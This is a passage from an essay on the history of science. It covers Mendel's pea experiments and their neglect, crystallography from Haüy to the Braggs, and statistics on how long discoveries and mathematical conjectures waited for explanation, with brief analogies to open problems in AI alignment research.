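| Pod colour | 428 green | 152 yellow | 2.82 |
| Flower position | 651 along the stem | 207 at the tip | 3.14 |
| Stem length | 787 long | 277 short | 2.84 |

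Nobody could have seen this in a few plants, because the proportions varied widely from one plant to the next. One of Mendel's hybrids had 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones, and another had 14 round and 15 wrinkled.

Darwin once got a similar result. According to Opitz and colleagues, he crossed ordinary snapdragons with a variety whose flowers have an abnormal shape. The hybrids were all ordinary, and their offspring consisted of 88 ordinary plants and 37 abnormal ones. Chance could easily produce this ratio of 2.4 to 1 in 125 plants if the true ratio were 3 to 1. Darwin published the figures in 1868 but did not recognize their significance. Counting was not enough, because one trait in 125 plants gives much less reason to suspect a fixed ratio than seven traits that all come out near 3 to 1.

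Mendel then grew the next generation, 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these plants, 193 produced only round seeds, while 372 produced both round and wrinkled seeds, again at about 3 to 1. About a third of the round seeds therefore bred true, and the other two thirds were hybrids like their parents. The ratio of 3 to 1 was really 1 to 2 to 1, with one true-breeding round seed for every two hybrids and one true-breeding wrinkled seed.

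### From the ratio to a theory

So far Mendel had an empirical law. To explain it, he supposed that a hybrid makes two kinds of egg cell in equal numbers, one for the round form (*A*) and one for the wrinkled form (*a*), that it makes two kinds of pollen in the same way, and that chance decides which pollen meets which egg. Then:

- *A* meets *A* in ½ × ½ = ¼ of cases, which gives a seed that breeds true for roundness.
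- *A* meets *a*, in either order, in ¼ + ¼ = ½ of cases, which gives a hybrid that looks round.
- *a* meets *a* in ¼ of cases, which gives a wrinkled seed.

Three quarters of the seeds look round, and a third of those breed true, as Mendel had found.

For two traits at once the theory needs one more assumption, that each trait behaves independently of the other. The share of seeds that are both round and yellow should then be ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and the four possible combinations should occur in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel obtained 556 seeds from hybrids for both traits:

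| Seeds | Counted | Expected from 9:3:3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round and yellow | 315 | 312.75 |
| Wrinkled and yellow | 101 | 104.25 |
| Round and green | 108 | 104.25 |
| Wrinkled and green | 32 | 34.75 |

He had found these ratios before he explained them, so they were weak evidence for the explanation. His best test was a new kind of cross, between the double hybrids and plants that bred true for wrinkled, green seeds. The theory predicted four kinds of seed in equal numbers. He counted 31, 26, 27 and 26 with the hybrid as the mother, and 24, 25, 22 and 27 with the hybrid as the father.

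The theory also explained why some of Gärtner's conversions took more rounds of crossing than others, a difference he had only named, as "vigour". If two species differ in *n* traits, their hybrid makes 2ⁿ kinds of egg cell, and only one kind matches the species the breeder wants. With three traits, one plant in eight from the next cross should already match. With more traits, matching plants are rarer, and a breeder with a small garden will need extra rounds.

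There is no unit for how much a plant resembles its mother, so Mendel made heredity measurable by choosing traits he could count, such as whether a seed was wrinkled. Designers of tests for AI models also have to choose what to count. Mendel's choice limited what he could study, because many traits do not fall into such clear categories. If he had started with the colour of bean flowers, he might never have found a law. He crossed a white-flowered species of bean with a purple-red one, and of the hybrids' 31 offspring that flowered, one had white flowers and the rest ranged from purple-red to pale violet. He suggested that two independent factors might produce the colour, in which case 1 plant in 16 would be white, but he called this a mere supposition.

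Kuhn thought that refined measurement comes after theory, but we can't tell whether Mendel had guessed the theory before he began counting, because his successor as abbot burned Mendel's notes.

Mendel's figures may also fit his theory too closely. De Castro (2016), in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, recounts how the statistician Ronald Fisher put the odds of such close agreement at about 1 in 2,000. For example, for five of the traits, Mendel tested whether a plant was a hybrid by growing ten of its seeds. A hybrid has a chance of (¾)¹⁰, or about 6 percent, of producing ten dominant offspring and being mistaken for true-breeding. Mendel should therefore have identified about 63 percent of the plants as hybrids, but he reported 399 out of 600, which is 66.5 percent and almost exactly the two thirds expected without this error. Chance could explain that particular gap. Other botanists later obtained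 the same ratios, so the theory doesn't depend on the accuracy of Mendel's counts.

### Why so few people noticed

Mendel described his results in two lectures in Brünn in early 1865, and the local natural science society printed them the next year. According to MendelWeb, 115 copies of the journal are known to have gone out, and Mendel had 40 reprints made to send to other scientists. Vyskot and Siroky (2022), in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth*, maintain that publishing this way was normal at the time, and that local newspapers reported the lectures favourably. Several authors mentioned the paper in print before 1900 without grasping its main point. Carl Correns, one of the botanists who revived the theory in 1900, had come across the paper in 1896. Small circulation can therefore explain only part of the delay, since some biologists saw the paper and made no use of it.

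Mendel's most important reader was Carl Nägeli, professor of botany in Munich and a leading authority on hybrids, who corresponded with him for seven years. Nägeli was cautious in his letters but more definite in his private notes, which van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018) quote in *How Mendel’s Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*. He expected Mendel's true-breeding plants to vary again sooner or later, because he thought a plant descended from a hybrid must still have something of both grandparents in it. Mendel already had good evidence against this, having followed two of his traits for six generations without seeing any such change. He sent Nägeli seeds and instructions, but Nägeli did not repeat the experiments and ignored Mendel when publishing his own theory of heredity in 1884. Nägeli's reaction shows that an expert could read the paper, understand that it was about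 inherited traits and still not believe it, but it doesn't explain why all the other recipients did nothing.

Some biologists blame the delay on hawkweeds, dandelion relatives that Mendel worked on for years after the peas. Nobody knew at the time that most hawkweed seeds form without fertilisation and grow into clones of the mother plant. *Seeds of doubt* (Bicknell, Catanach and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Mendel removed the male parts from more than 5,000 of the tiny flowers, and he damaged his eyesight doing it. His hybrids differed from one another and then bred true, the opposite of what peas did. On the usual account, which Bicknell and colleagues accept, Mendel was trying to confirm his law in another plant and was bitterly disappointed.

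Van Dijk and Ellis (2016), in *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, disagree. Mendel had written in his pea paper that some hybrids breed true and are essentially different from pea hybrids. They think he picked hawkweeds because he expected to find such hybrids there, and was therefore surprised only by the differences among the hybrids. They also show that he had begun the work before he first wrote to Nägeli, so Nägeli cannot have led him into it.

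Whichever account is right, the hawkweeds don't explain much of the neglect. Mendel's paper on them appeared in 1870, when biologists had already ignored his paper on peas for four years. William Bateson and Edith Saunders took up Mendel's theory after 1900 even though they thought hawkweeds might follow a separate type of inheritance.

Biologists were also occupied with other questions. According to *Mendel and Darwin*, the role of hybrids in forming new species was among the most heavily researched topics of Mendel's lifetime, and Darwin gave hybrids a chapter of *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin's book may have drawn attention away from Mendel, though *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports vigorous dispute over this explanation. The simple version of the explanation is hard to accept, because the theory of natural selection made heredity more important,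 and both Darwin and Nägeli published theories of heredity. More likely, they wanted a different sort of theory. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sends particles to the germ cells, a theory meant to cover the whole organism and the effects of its surroundings. Mendel's ratio of round to wrinkled peas must have seemed a very small contribution to that problem.

Several historians go further and doubt that Mendel was proposing a theory of heredity. They see him as a hybridist in the tradition of Gärtner who wanted to know whether crossing could create new species, and they think later geneticists read their own subject into his work. The word "inheritance" appears only once in his paper, and not in the title. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that Mendel's abbot, Cyrill Napp, had told a meeting of sheep breeders in 1837 that the real question was what is inherited and how. Napp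 later had a greenhouse built for Mendel's experiments.

Mendel had an explanatory theory of the ratios, whatever he hoped to learn about species. He stated what kinds of germ cell a hybrid makes and in what proportions, derived his ratios from this, and tested it with a new prediction. The historians do have a point about the details. Mendel wrote *A* for a true-breeding plant where a geneticist would write *AA*, and Vyskot and Siroky stress that the botanists of 1900 formulated the laws named after him. The doubt about his aims is more relevant to how other people read him. A reader of "Experiments on Plant Hybrids" in 1866 could reasonably have taken it for one more report on hybrids.

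The best explanation is probably that Mendel was asking a different question from his readers, and the paper's small circulation made matters worse. By 1900 biologists had worked out how germ cells form, and Correns, Hugo de Vries and Erich von Tschermak had each been crossing plants and counting single traits, as Mendel had. Correns wrote that he thought he had found something new, until he realised that Mendel had obtained the same results and explained them in the same way.

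The three botanists who published in 1900 may not have worked fully independently, so their timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the field was ready for the theory. Correns had seen Mendel's paper four years earlier, and De Castro reports doubts about how much de Vries worked out for himself before reading it.

### Half a century without a physical basis

Walter Sutton in 1903 and Theodor Boveri in 1904 connected Mendel's theory with chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus. Chromosomes come in pairs, and the members of a pair separate when germ cells form, as Mendel's theory requires of *A* and *a*. Nobody yet knew what the hereditary material was. Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed in 1944 that DNA can transfer an inherited trait between bacteria, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure in 1953.

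In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of several genes along a fruit fly chromosome just by counting offspring. This worked because genes that lie close together tend to be inherited together, which is an exception to Mendel's assumption that traits are independent. Biologists were therefore using Mendel's theory and correcting it decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. A theory of sycophancy might likewise be useful before anyone can trace the behaviour to particular parts of a neural network.

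### Waiting for a theory and waiting for readers

Counting from Knight's paper, a theory of heredity took 67 years to appear and 101 to be taken up. Different things would have shortened the wait before 1866 and the wait after it. Before Mendel, botanists needed to choose better what to observe, and another hundred workers following Gärtner's methods would mostly have added more results of the same kind. After 1866 the necessary observations had been made, and more of them did not help. In 1870 Mendel wrote to Nägeli that his experiments with stocks, maize and the four-o'clock flower (*Mirabilis*) had come out exactly like those with peas. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mendel’s controlled pollination experiments in Mirabilis jalapa*, also regard the *Mirabilis* work as confirming his theory. These results did not change the mind of Nägeli, the one expert who heard about them.

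Mendel's case shows how hard it is to judge from inside a field whether a theory is still missing, though only counts across many papers could show how often correct theories go unread. A well-informed botanist in 1880 would have correctly said that heredity had no accepted theory, but would have been wrong to conclude that nobody had found one, because Mendel had published his 14 years earlier. Similarly, the lack of an accepted theory of sycophancy or reward hacking in AI alignment does not prove that no one has published a correct one.

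## How crystallography had a geometry before it had an instrument

Unlike Mendel's theory of heredity, the theory of crystals had plenty of readers in the 19th century, but nobody could test it. By 1891 mathematicians had listed all 230 ways a pattern can repeat in three dimensions, yet crystallographers could not tell which one any actual crystal followed. They began to find out in 1912 and 1913, when physicists learned to examine crystals with X-rays.

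### Measuring angles

Two pieces of quartz can look very different, and in 1564 the naturalist Conrad Gessner wrote that crystals differ in their angles. In 1669 the Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno wrote that the faces vary in number and size but the angles between corresponding faces stay the same. He was right, but Molčanov and Stilinović point out in *Chemical Crystallography before X-ray Diffraction* that he mentioned no measurements and studied little except quartz. This makes 1669 a doubtful date for the first careful report of the rule.

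In about 1780 Arnould Carangeot was making clay models of crystals for his employer, the collector Jean-Baptiste Romé de l'Isle, and he invented the contact goniometer to get their angles right. Its error was at least a quarter of a degree, but it was accurate enough for Romé de l'Isle to show that Steno's law held for other minerals too. René-Just Haüy, a French priest and mineralogist, then measured some crystals labelled "sulphate of baryta" and found that the angles of those from Sicily differed by a couple of degrees from the angles of those from Derbyshire. Chemical analysis showed that the Sicilian crystals contained strontium instead of barium.

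In 1809, William Wollaston described a better instrument, an optical goniometer that used the crystal's faces as mirrors. The observer caught a reflection from one face, turned the crystal until the next face reflected light the same way, and read off the angle of the turn. Later versions were accurate to 1/120 of a degree. Crystallographers could now easily distinguish calcite, with an angle of 105°5′, from the similar minerals dolomite (106°15′) and siderite (107°0′).

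According to IUCr's *Laue's Discovery of X-ray Diffraction by Crystals*, Paul Groth, a professor in Munich, published a five-volume review of measurements on more than 9,000 substances between 1906 and 1919. When he started, nobody knew the internal structure of any of them. Angles could not reveal the size of the units that make up a crystal, because enlarging a shape leaves its angles unchanged.

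### Haüy's blocks

Haüy had an explanation for the angles by 1801. Calcite crystals of different shapes all break into pieces of the same shape, so he supposed that every crystal is a stack of tiny identical blocks. A sloping face is then a staircase with steps too small to see. Since a step must be a whole number of blocks wide and high, only certain slopes are possible.

Pyrite, for example, often grows as crystals with twelve five-sided faces. Haüy supposed that they were built from cubic blocks, with each layer set back two blocks for every block of height. The slope is therefore the angle whose tangent is ½, or 26.57°, and two such slopes meet at a ridge with an angle of 180° − 2 × 26.57° = 126.87°, or 126°52′. *Crystallography from Haüy to Laue* (Kubbinga, 2012) gives the measured angle as 127°56′. The calculation was more accurate than the measurement, because pyrite really is cubic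 and geometry then fixes the angle.

So 132 years after Steno, Haüy had a theory that explained Steno's law. He also thought that each substance had its own shape of block, although different substances could share very symmetrical shapes such as the cube. But in 1819 Eilhard Mitscherlich reported that phosphates and the corresponding arsenates form nearly identical crystals. Chemists also knew that calcium carbonate crystallises in more than one form.

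A further objection came from the study of elasticity, as Paul Ewald recounts in IUCr's *Crystallography*, a chapter of the history he edited for the International Union of Crystallography in 1962. In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy calculated how a crystal should stretch and bend if its molecules form a regular array and attract or repel one another along the lines between them. In general, 21 constants describe a crystal's elasticity, but Cauchy's model implied relations among them that left only 15 independent. In 1887 Woldemar Voigt's measurements showed convincingly that real crystals do not obey those relations.

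Max Born found the mistake in 1913. Cauchy had assumed that each repeating unit held only one molecule. Two or more molecules can shift relative to one another when the crystal bends, and then the relations no longer follow. A good experiment had counted against a true idea because of this extra assumption, which nobody had thought to question.

Ewald thought the elasticity problem had kept scientists from seriously using the idea of internal regularity for more than seventy years. Lawrence Bragg, who worked out the first crystal structures, gave a different impression in his Nobel lecture, *The diffraction of X-rays by crystals* (1922). He credited the geometers with showing that atoms or molecules in a crystal must form a regular pattern. They had actually shown what follows if the pattern is regular. *The success story of crystallography* (2011) reports that many scientists still doubted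 this regularity before 1912.

### Fourteen lattices and 230 space groups

A lattice is an endless array of points that looks the same from every point, as long as the viewer faces the same direction. The corners of identical bricks in a regular stack form a lattice. Moritz Frankenheim counted 15 types of lattice, and in about 1850 Auguste Bravais showed that there are only 14, because two of Frankenheim's were the same.

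The number is so small because repetition rules out most kinds of symmetry. Suppose a lattice looked the same after a turn of 72°, a fifth of a circle. Some shifts at right angles to the axis carry the lattice onto itself. Let *a* be the length of the shortest. Turning that shift by 144°, or twice 72°, gives another such shift of the same length. Making one after the other also carries the lattice onto itself, and the combined shift has length 2*a* × cos 72° ≈ 0.62*a*. This is shorter than the shortest shift, so no such lattice can exist.

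For turns of a seventh of a circle or less, the difference between two neighbouring shifts is also too short. Only turns of a half, a third, a quarter and a sixth remain, which are the ones crystallographers had found in real crystals. By 1830 they knew that such turns combine with reflections in only 32 ways, called the crystal classes.

Leonhard Sohncke looked for arrangements of points in which a person who jumped from any point to another could turn and see the same view, as on a spiral staircase, and he found 65. Arthur Schoenflies and Evgraf Fedorov, working independently, also allowed the new view to be a mirror image of the old one, and both arrived at 230 arrangements in 1891.

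Each of these 230 space groups is the complete set of moves (shifts, turns, reflections and their combinations) that leave an endless pattern unchanged. Ewald compares a space group to a kaleidoscope. An object of any shape can sit anywhere inside, and the moves determine where all its copies go. Mathematicians could therefore complete the list without knowing whether the object was an atom, a molecule or a cluster of molecules. For the same reason, they could not learn from the list what any particular crystal contained.

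A crystal's shape and physical properties usually revealed its class, but each of the 32 classes contained, on average, about seven of the 230 space groups. In 1911 Ewald wanted to test a calculation on a crystal with the simplest kind of rectangular lattice, so he asked Groth for one. Groth suggested anhydrite, which splits cleanly along three perpendicular planes, and said it was nearly certain to have that lattice. When crystallographers determined anhydrite's structure in 1925, they found a different lattice, with four formula units in each cell.

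### What X-rays were

No microscope could have settled the matter, because a microscope cannot show details smaller than the wavelength it uses. Ewald estimated the spacing in a crystal at perhaps 1/500 or 1/1,000 of the wavelength of visible light.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, but physicists disagreed about what they were. Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich thought they were electromagnetic pulses about 1 Å wide. William Bragg, Lawrence's father, thought they were particles, because they knocked electrons out of only a few of the atoms they passed. Röntgen had repeatedly looked for diffraction, the spreading and interference that would show they were waves. In an 1897 report, quoted in IUCr's *The Beginnings*, he described sending the rays through plates he had cut from crystals in different directions. The direction of the cut made no difference to how much passed through.

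Early in 1912 Ewald described his thesis to Max Laue, a theorist in Sommerfeld's group, who asked how far apart the units in a crystal were. When Laue heard how small the distance was, he thought a crystal might diffract X-rays. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping tried the experiment that spring with copper sulfate and recorded a pattern of spots on a photographic plate.

*Disputed discovery* (2011) shows that Laue's reasons were partly wrong. He expected the interference to come from X-rays that the crystal's own atoms gave off, and he thought the pattern involved only a few wavelengths. Glazer and Jenkin, in *The Dawn of X-ray Crystallography*, add that with a beam of only one wavelength, Friedrich and Knipping would very probably have seen nothing.

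The experiment tested two uncertain ideas together, that crystals are regular inside and that X-rays are waves of about the right length for crystals to diffract. The spots supported both ideas. A failure would not have shown which one was false, and Röntgen's failures had not settled either question.

William Bragg at first tried to explain the spots by particles travelling down "avenues" between the atoms. Lawrence, then 22, gave up this explanation after noticing that the spots were round when the plate was close to the crystal and elliptical when it was farther away, as reflection from flat sheets of atoms would produce. William soon accepted that X-rays diffract, but he thought his evidence for particles was still valid. Quantum theory later provided the "one theory which possesses the capabilities of both" that he wanted.

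### Bragg's law

Lawrence Bragg treated a crystal as a stack of parallel sheets of atoms, a distance *d* apart, each of which reflects a little of the beam. Let the beam strike the sheets at an angle *θ*, measured from the sheet itself. A ray that reflects from the second sheet travels farther than one that reflects from the first, by *d* sin *θ* on the way in and *d* sin *θ* on the way out. The two reflected waves reinforce each other if the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths:

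*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*, with *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The angle must be almost exactly right because there are so many sheets. If the extra distance is 1.01 wavelengths instead of 1, the wave from the fiftieth sheet below the first is half a wavelength out of step and cancels the wave from the first.

The law also explains why Friedrich and Knipping were lucky to have a beam of mixed wavelengths. Their crystal did not move, so each set of sheets had a fixed *d* and *θ* and could reflect only a wavelength that satisfied the law.

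### A measurement that assumed its answer

Using the law requires knowing either the wavelength or the spacing, and in 1912 nobody had an accurate value for either. The Braggs calculated the spacing in rock salt (sodium chloride) by assuming a structure for it.

Suppose the atoms sit at the corners of small cubes of side *d*, with sodium and chlorine alternating along every edge. Each cube has eight corners and shares each corner with seven other cubes, so there is one atom per cube. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together take up a volume of 2*d*³. Their volume also follows from the formula weight of salt (58.44 grams per mole), its density (2.165 grams per cubic centimetre) and Avogadro's number, the number of formula units in a mole:

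2*d*³ = 58.44 / (2.165 × 6.022 × 10²³) = 4.48 × 10⁻²³ cm³.

So *d*³ = 2.24 × 10⁻²³ cm³, and *d* = 2.82 × 10⁻⁸ cm, or 2.82 Å. X-rays with a wavelength of 0.71 Å should reflect from these sheets at an angle of 7.2°, because sin *θ* = 0.71/(2 × 2.82) = 0.126. The second reflection, with *n* = 2, should come at 14.6°.

The Braggs worked in the other direction, using the spacing to calculate the wavelength from angles measured with a spectrometer William had built. Their first attempt, in Bragg and Bragg (1913), *The Reflection of X-rays by Crystals*, gave the wrong answer. IUCr's *The Immediate Sequels to Laue's Discovery* explains that they had assumed a cube of side 2*d* holds four atoms of average weight, when it holds four sodium and four chlorine atoms. Half the matter at the same density fills half the volume, so their spacing was too small by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2. A wavelength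 of 1.10 Å would come out as 0.87 Å, even if they measured the angle perfectly. The thermometer makers had faced a similar circular problem.

William Pope, a Cambridge chemist, had already guessed an alternating arrangement by thinking of atoms as packed spheres. Lawrence found the correct structure by comparing photographs of several salts, which he could do without knowing the wavelength. Potassium chloride gave the pattern of a simple cubic lattice. Potassium bromide gave the pattern of a face-centred lattice, which has points at the corners of a cube and in the middle of each face. The pattern from sodium chloride matched neither of these.

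Pope's arrangement explains all of these if heavier atoms scatter X-rays more strongly. Potassium and chlorine have similar weights (39 and 35.5), so potassium chloride behaves like a lattice of identical atoms. Bromine (80) is much heavier than potassium, so its atoms dominate the pattern of potassium bromide. Taken alone, the bromine atoms form a face-centred lattice. Sodium (23) and chlorine fall in between.

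Lawrence published this argument in *The Structure of Some Crystals as Indicated by Their Diffraction of X-rays* (1913). He obtained a wavelength of 1.10 Å for a strong line from platinum and a distance of 2.783 Å between sodium and chlorine, about 1 percent too low. He conceded that he could not strictly rule out groups of four molecules at each point of the lattice, which would make the wavelength 1.59 times as long.

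William checked the result another way. Planck's constant gives the energy of an X-ray quantum from its wavelength, and earlier experiments had measured the energy needed to produce X-rays as penetrating as the platinum line. Those experiments implied an energy of 2.14 × 10⁻⁸ erg. The table compares the three possible structures. William calculated the middle energy, and the other two follow from it.

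| Assumption about rock salt | Wavelength (Å) | Energy (10⁻⁸ erg) |
|---|---|---|
| Four average atoms per cube (the early mistake) | 0.87 | 2.24 |
| Four sodium and four chlorine atoms per cube | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Groups of four molecules at each point | 1.75 | 1.12 |

IUCr regards this as independent confirmation, but the confirmation is weak. The energy test is evidence against the groups of four, but it fits the early mistake better than the correct structure.

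Diamond provided a better check. The number of atoms calculated for its repeating cube varies with the third power of the assumed wavelength, so the three wavelengths in the table imply 4, 8 and 32 atoms. Four carbon atoms would form a single face-centred lattice, which should reflect X-rays from certain sheets at *n* = 2, but the Braggs found no such reflection. Eight atoms, in two interleaved lattices, explain its absence and give every carbon atom four neighbours, as chemists expected from its four bonds. In 1925 Arthur Compton and Richard Doan measured X-ray wavelengths with a ruled grating, whose spacing did not depend on any crystal structure, and their results agreed closely with those from crystals.

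### How quickly structures followed

Lawrence's paper on rock salt reached the Royal Society on 26 June 1913, little more than a year after the first diffraction spots. The diamond paper came directly after it. Leeds University Library's *The earliest determinations of crystal structure* says that a Cambridge demonstrator had lent the diamond against his professor's orders. By the outbreak of war in August 1914, the Braggs had also solved fluorspar, zincblende, pyrite, calcite and several others.

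Progress then slowed. In the simplest crystals, symmetry fixes the position of every atom, but in pyrite the sulphur atoms can lie anywhere along certain lines, and Lawrence had to work out their positions from the strength of the reflections. For many years crystallographers could handle only two or three such unknown positions in one crystal. In 1922 Bragg said that very few crystals had been analysed, all of them simple. *The success story of crystallography* dates the basic theory of the method to 1920 and reports that crystallographers had solved many inorganic structures by 1930.

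Crystallographers later had to wait for another instrument, the computer. In 1934, one of the longer calculations for copper sulfate took two people about two days. More direct methods for finding structures had their foundations by the early 1950s but became useful programs only in the 1960s.

It is hard to say how much the ready-made geometry helped. Ewald thought Pope's packed spheres helped more with solving the first structures than the systematic theories did. The space groups became important for harder crystals, especially after Paul Niggli published tables of them in 1919 and showed how missing reflections narrow down which space group a crystal has. Most of the benefit of the geometers' work therefore came almost thirty years after they did it.

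### Waiting for an instrument

Crystallographers waited 111 years, from Haüy's treatise of 1801 to Laue's experiment, for a direct test of internal regularity because they had no way to look inside a crystal. Adding another thousand substances to Groth's catalogue would not have given them one, and neither would more work on the space groups, since the list was already complete. Spectroscopists, by contrast, had lacked ideas from other fields, and Mendel's theory had lacked recognition.

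Even so, the lack of an instrument explains the wait only until 1895. Physicists had X-ray tubes from then on, and Röntgen had put crystals in front of one by 1897. The wait lasted another 17 years because nobody had combined the optics of waves with the geometry of crystals. Laue knew the optics, but according to Ewald, he learned only from their conversation that people thought crystals were regular inside.

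Researchers can recognise a missing instrument more easily than a missing idea. In 1900 a crystallographer could have stated the open question exactly (which space group a crystal had, and how large its unit cell was) and known that the wavelength of visible light was too long to answer it. But the crystallographer could not have said when the answer would come, because nobody knew that X-ray tubes, which were already in use, were the missing instrument. Alignment researchers are in nearly the reverse position, because they can already see inside a neural network but have no list of the possible structures to look for.

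## Counts across many discoveries, and the cases still waiting

The histories of spectral lines, heredity and crystals each include a wait of about a century, but these famous cases may not be typical. To find out how long such waits usually last, researchers would have to choose discoveries by a fixed rule and count all of them, including the obscure ones.

### Fifty-three years of physics prizes

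Schindler (2025) made such a count in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, using the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024. The 53 prizes came with 71 official citations, because the committee sometimes splits a prize between two achievements. Schindler set aside 27 citations for instruments, 10 for general theory and 1 for modelling. The other 33 honoured the discovery of a new kind of thing, such as the Higgs boson, or a new property. He recorded when someone first observed each one and when someone first had an at least partly correct idea of what it was.

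In 19 of the 33 discoveries, the observation came first. The median wait for a correct concept was 1 year, and the mean was 13.1 years. In the other 14, the theory came first, and the median wait for an observation was 38 years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson almost 50 years before an experiment found it in 2012. Schindler points out that such experiments can be very hard to build, and that the committee may prefer predictions that were especially difficult to test.

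The median wait between observation and concept is an encouraging 1 year, but the mean is 13.1 years. At least ten of the 19 waits lasted a year or less, and in six of those the concept came in the same year as the observation. All 19 waits add up to about 249 years, and the ten shortest account for only about 4 of those years, so the other nine averaged about 27 years each.

One of the nine was superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some metals at very low temperatures. Physicists observed it in 1911 and explained it 46 years later. Without that case the mean wait falls only to 11.3 years, so superconductivity was not the only long wait. A physicist with a new observation had a good chance of an explanation within a year, but after two years without one, the median of 1 year was no longer a good guide to how much longer the wait would be.

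Some waits were short because a suitable theory already existed. In 1967 James Bjorken predicted a pattern in the behaviour of subatomic particles, and experimenters found it the next year without using his prediction. They then asked Bjorken to help them interpret their results, which were the first compelling evidence for quarks. Schindler reasonably counts this as a case where observation came first. But the wait lasted only as long as it took the experimenters to find the right theorist, which is much easier than inventing a theory.

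Physicists also needed time to trust a correct concept. When observation came first, the committee gave the prize a median of 15.5 years after the concept appeared, compared with 7 years after the observation when theory came first. Didier Queloz, who discovered the first planet around another sun-like star with Michel Mayor in 1995, recalled years of scepticism. The planet was about the size of Jupiter but orbited so close to its star that the accepted account of planet formation did not allow for it.

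### What the prize committee leaves out

Schindler found only one prize for a phenomenon that nobody had yet correctly explained, the 1987 award for high-temperature superconductors. The committee sensibly tends to reward phenomena that have been explained, but this leaves almost all the unexplained ones out of the sample. Suppose physicists observed 100 new phenomena in 1980, explained 50 of them within a year and never explained the rest. The median wait among prizes for the explained ones would be a year or less, as it would be if physicists had explained 99 within a year.

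A discovery that waited a long time for a theory can still get onto the list if someone eventually explains it. In four of the 19 cases the experimenters had died by the time of the award and the committee honoured the theorists, as it did for superconductivity in 1972. The committee has also become slower. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) found that about 11 percent of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with about 60 percent after 1985. The longer delay gives theorists more time to explain an observation before the committee considers it, but it also means that many observations from the past two decades are not yet on the list, whether or not anyone has explained them.

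The field affects these counts as much as how the discoveries were selected. By 1972 physicists could try to explain an odd result with quantum mechanics and relativity, which they had tested for decades. Botanists before Mendel had nothing comparable. Schindler cautions that his results cover only physics, and only discoveries of the highest standard. They are good evidence that a mature science often explains its successes quickly, but they reveal little about a science still looking for its first accepted theory.

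### Conjectures and the arithmetic of unfinished waits

A fairer count would include the failures. Mathematics is convenient for this because mathematicians keep lists of conjectures, statements that have been proposed but not yet proved or disproved, and know when each was posed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports the results in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

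A conjecture that has been open for 60 years will have taken at least 60 years to solve, but nobody knows the full wait. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving out censored cases can badly distort an estimate of the average wait. Suppose mathematicians solved two of five conjectures, one after 10 years and another after 40, and the other three are still open after 25, 60 and 90 years. The solved ones took 25 years on average, which is too low an estimate for all five because two of the open ones have already gone unsolved for more than twice that long.

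AI Impacts used a standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of cases still open at each age and counts each open case only up to its current age. All five conjectures in the example were open until age 10, when mathematicians solved one, so the share falls to 4/5. The conjecture that is now 25 years old drops out after that age, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at 40. Three remain at age 40, when mathematicians solved one, so the share still open falls to 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or about 53 percent.

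For the real list, the estimated share falls along a curve close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. The share still open after *T* years is 2^(−*T*/117), so

chance of resolution within *T* years = 1 − 2^(−*T*/117).

For *T* = 10 this is 1 − 0.942, or about 6 percent, and for *T* = 20 it is about 11 percent. An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being resolved in the next ten years, so one that has been open for a century has the same chance as one posed today.

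Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, made a separate estimate from 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved and 84 open. Their best fit was a rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. The two estimates give noticeably different chances of a solution:

| Within | Half-life of 117 years | Rate of 0.01 a year |
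|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 10% |
| 20 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 26% | 39% |
| 100 years | 45% | 63% |

Both estimates come from Wikipedia's lists, which are a biased sample. Bergal notes that hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the waits look too long. Old conjectures may be easier to remember if someone solved them, which would make the waits look too short. The last hundred years of the curve also contain few data points. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures are missing because they were solved within a few years or decades, before they could become famous. Hisano and Sornette also could not tell an exponential curve from several others, so the claim that age makes no difference is a convenient assumption with little evidence.

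Growth in a field also makes long waits look rarer than they are. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures rose by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, mathematicians posed only *e*^(−0.02 × 50), or 37 percent, as many conjectures 50 years ago as they do now. Long waits are therefore scarce among solved conjectures partly because there are fewer old conjectures to solve. In a young field that is growing much faster than 2 percent a year, nearly all the solved puzzles will be ones that took little time, even if most puzzles turn out to take a long time.

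An earlier forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland ignored the open cases. They used 18 solved problems to estimate a chance of about 50 percent that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41 percent. Nobody settled it in time, but a single miss is very weak evidence against either figure.

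Bergal suggests that the conjecture data may help with open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble ones in mathematics. Explaining sycophancy resembles a mathematical problem only slightly, because mathematicians agree on what a conjecture says and what would count as proving it, while alignment researchers have no such agreement about sycophancy. Both counts also predate 2026, when AI systems settled several well-known conjectures.

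### Papers that nobody reads for decades

Mendel's case raised the possibility that a correct theory of some puzzling phenomenon is already in print. Researchers who study citations have searched on a large scale for neglected papers. They call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts almost no citations for many years and then suddenly becomes popular.

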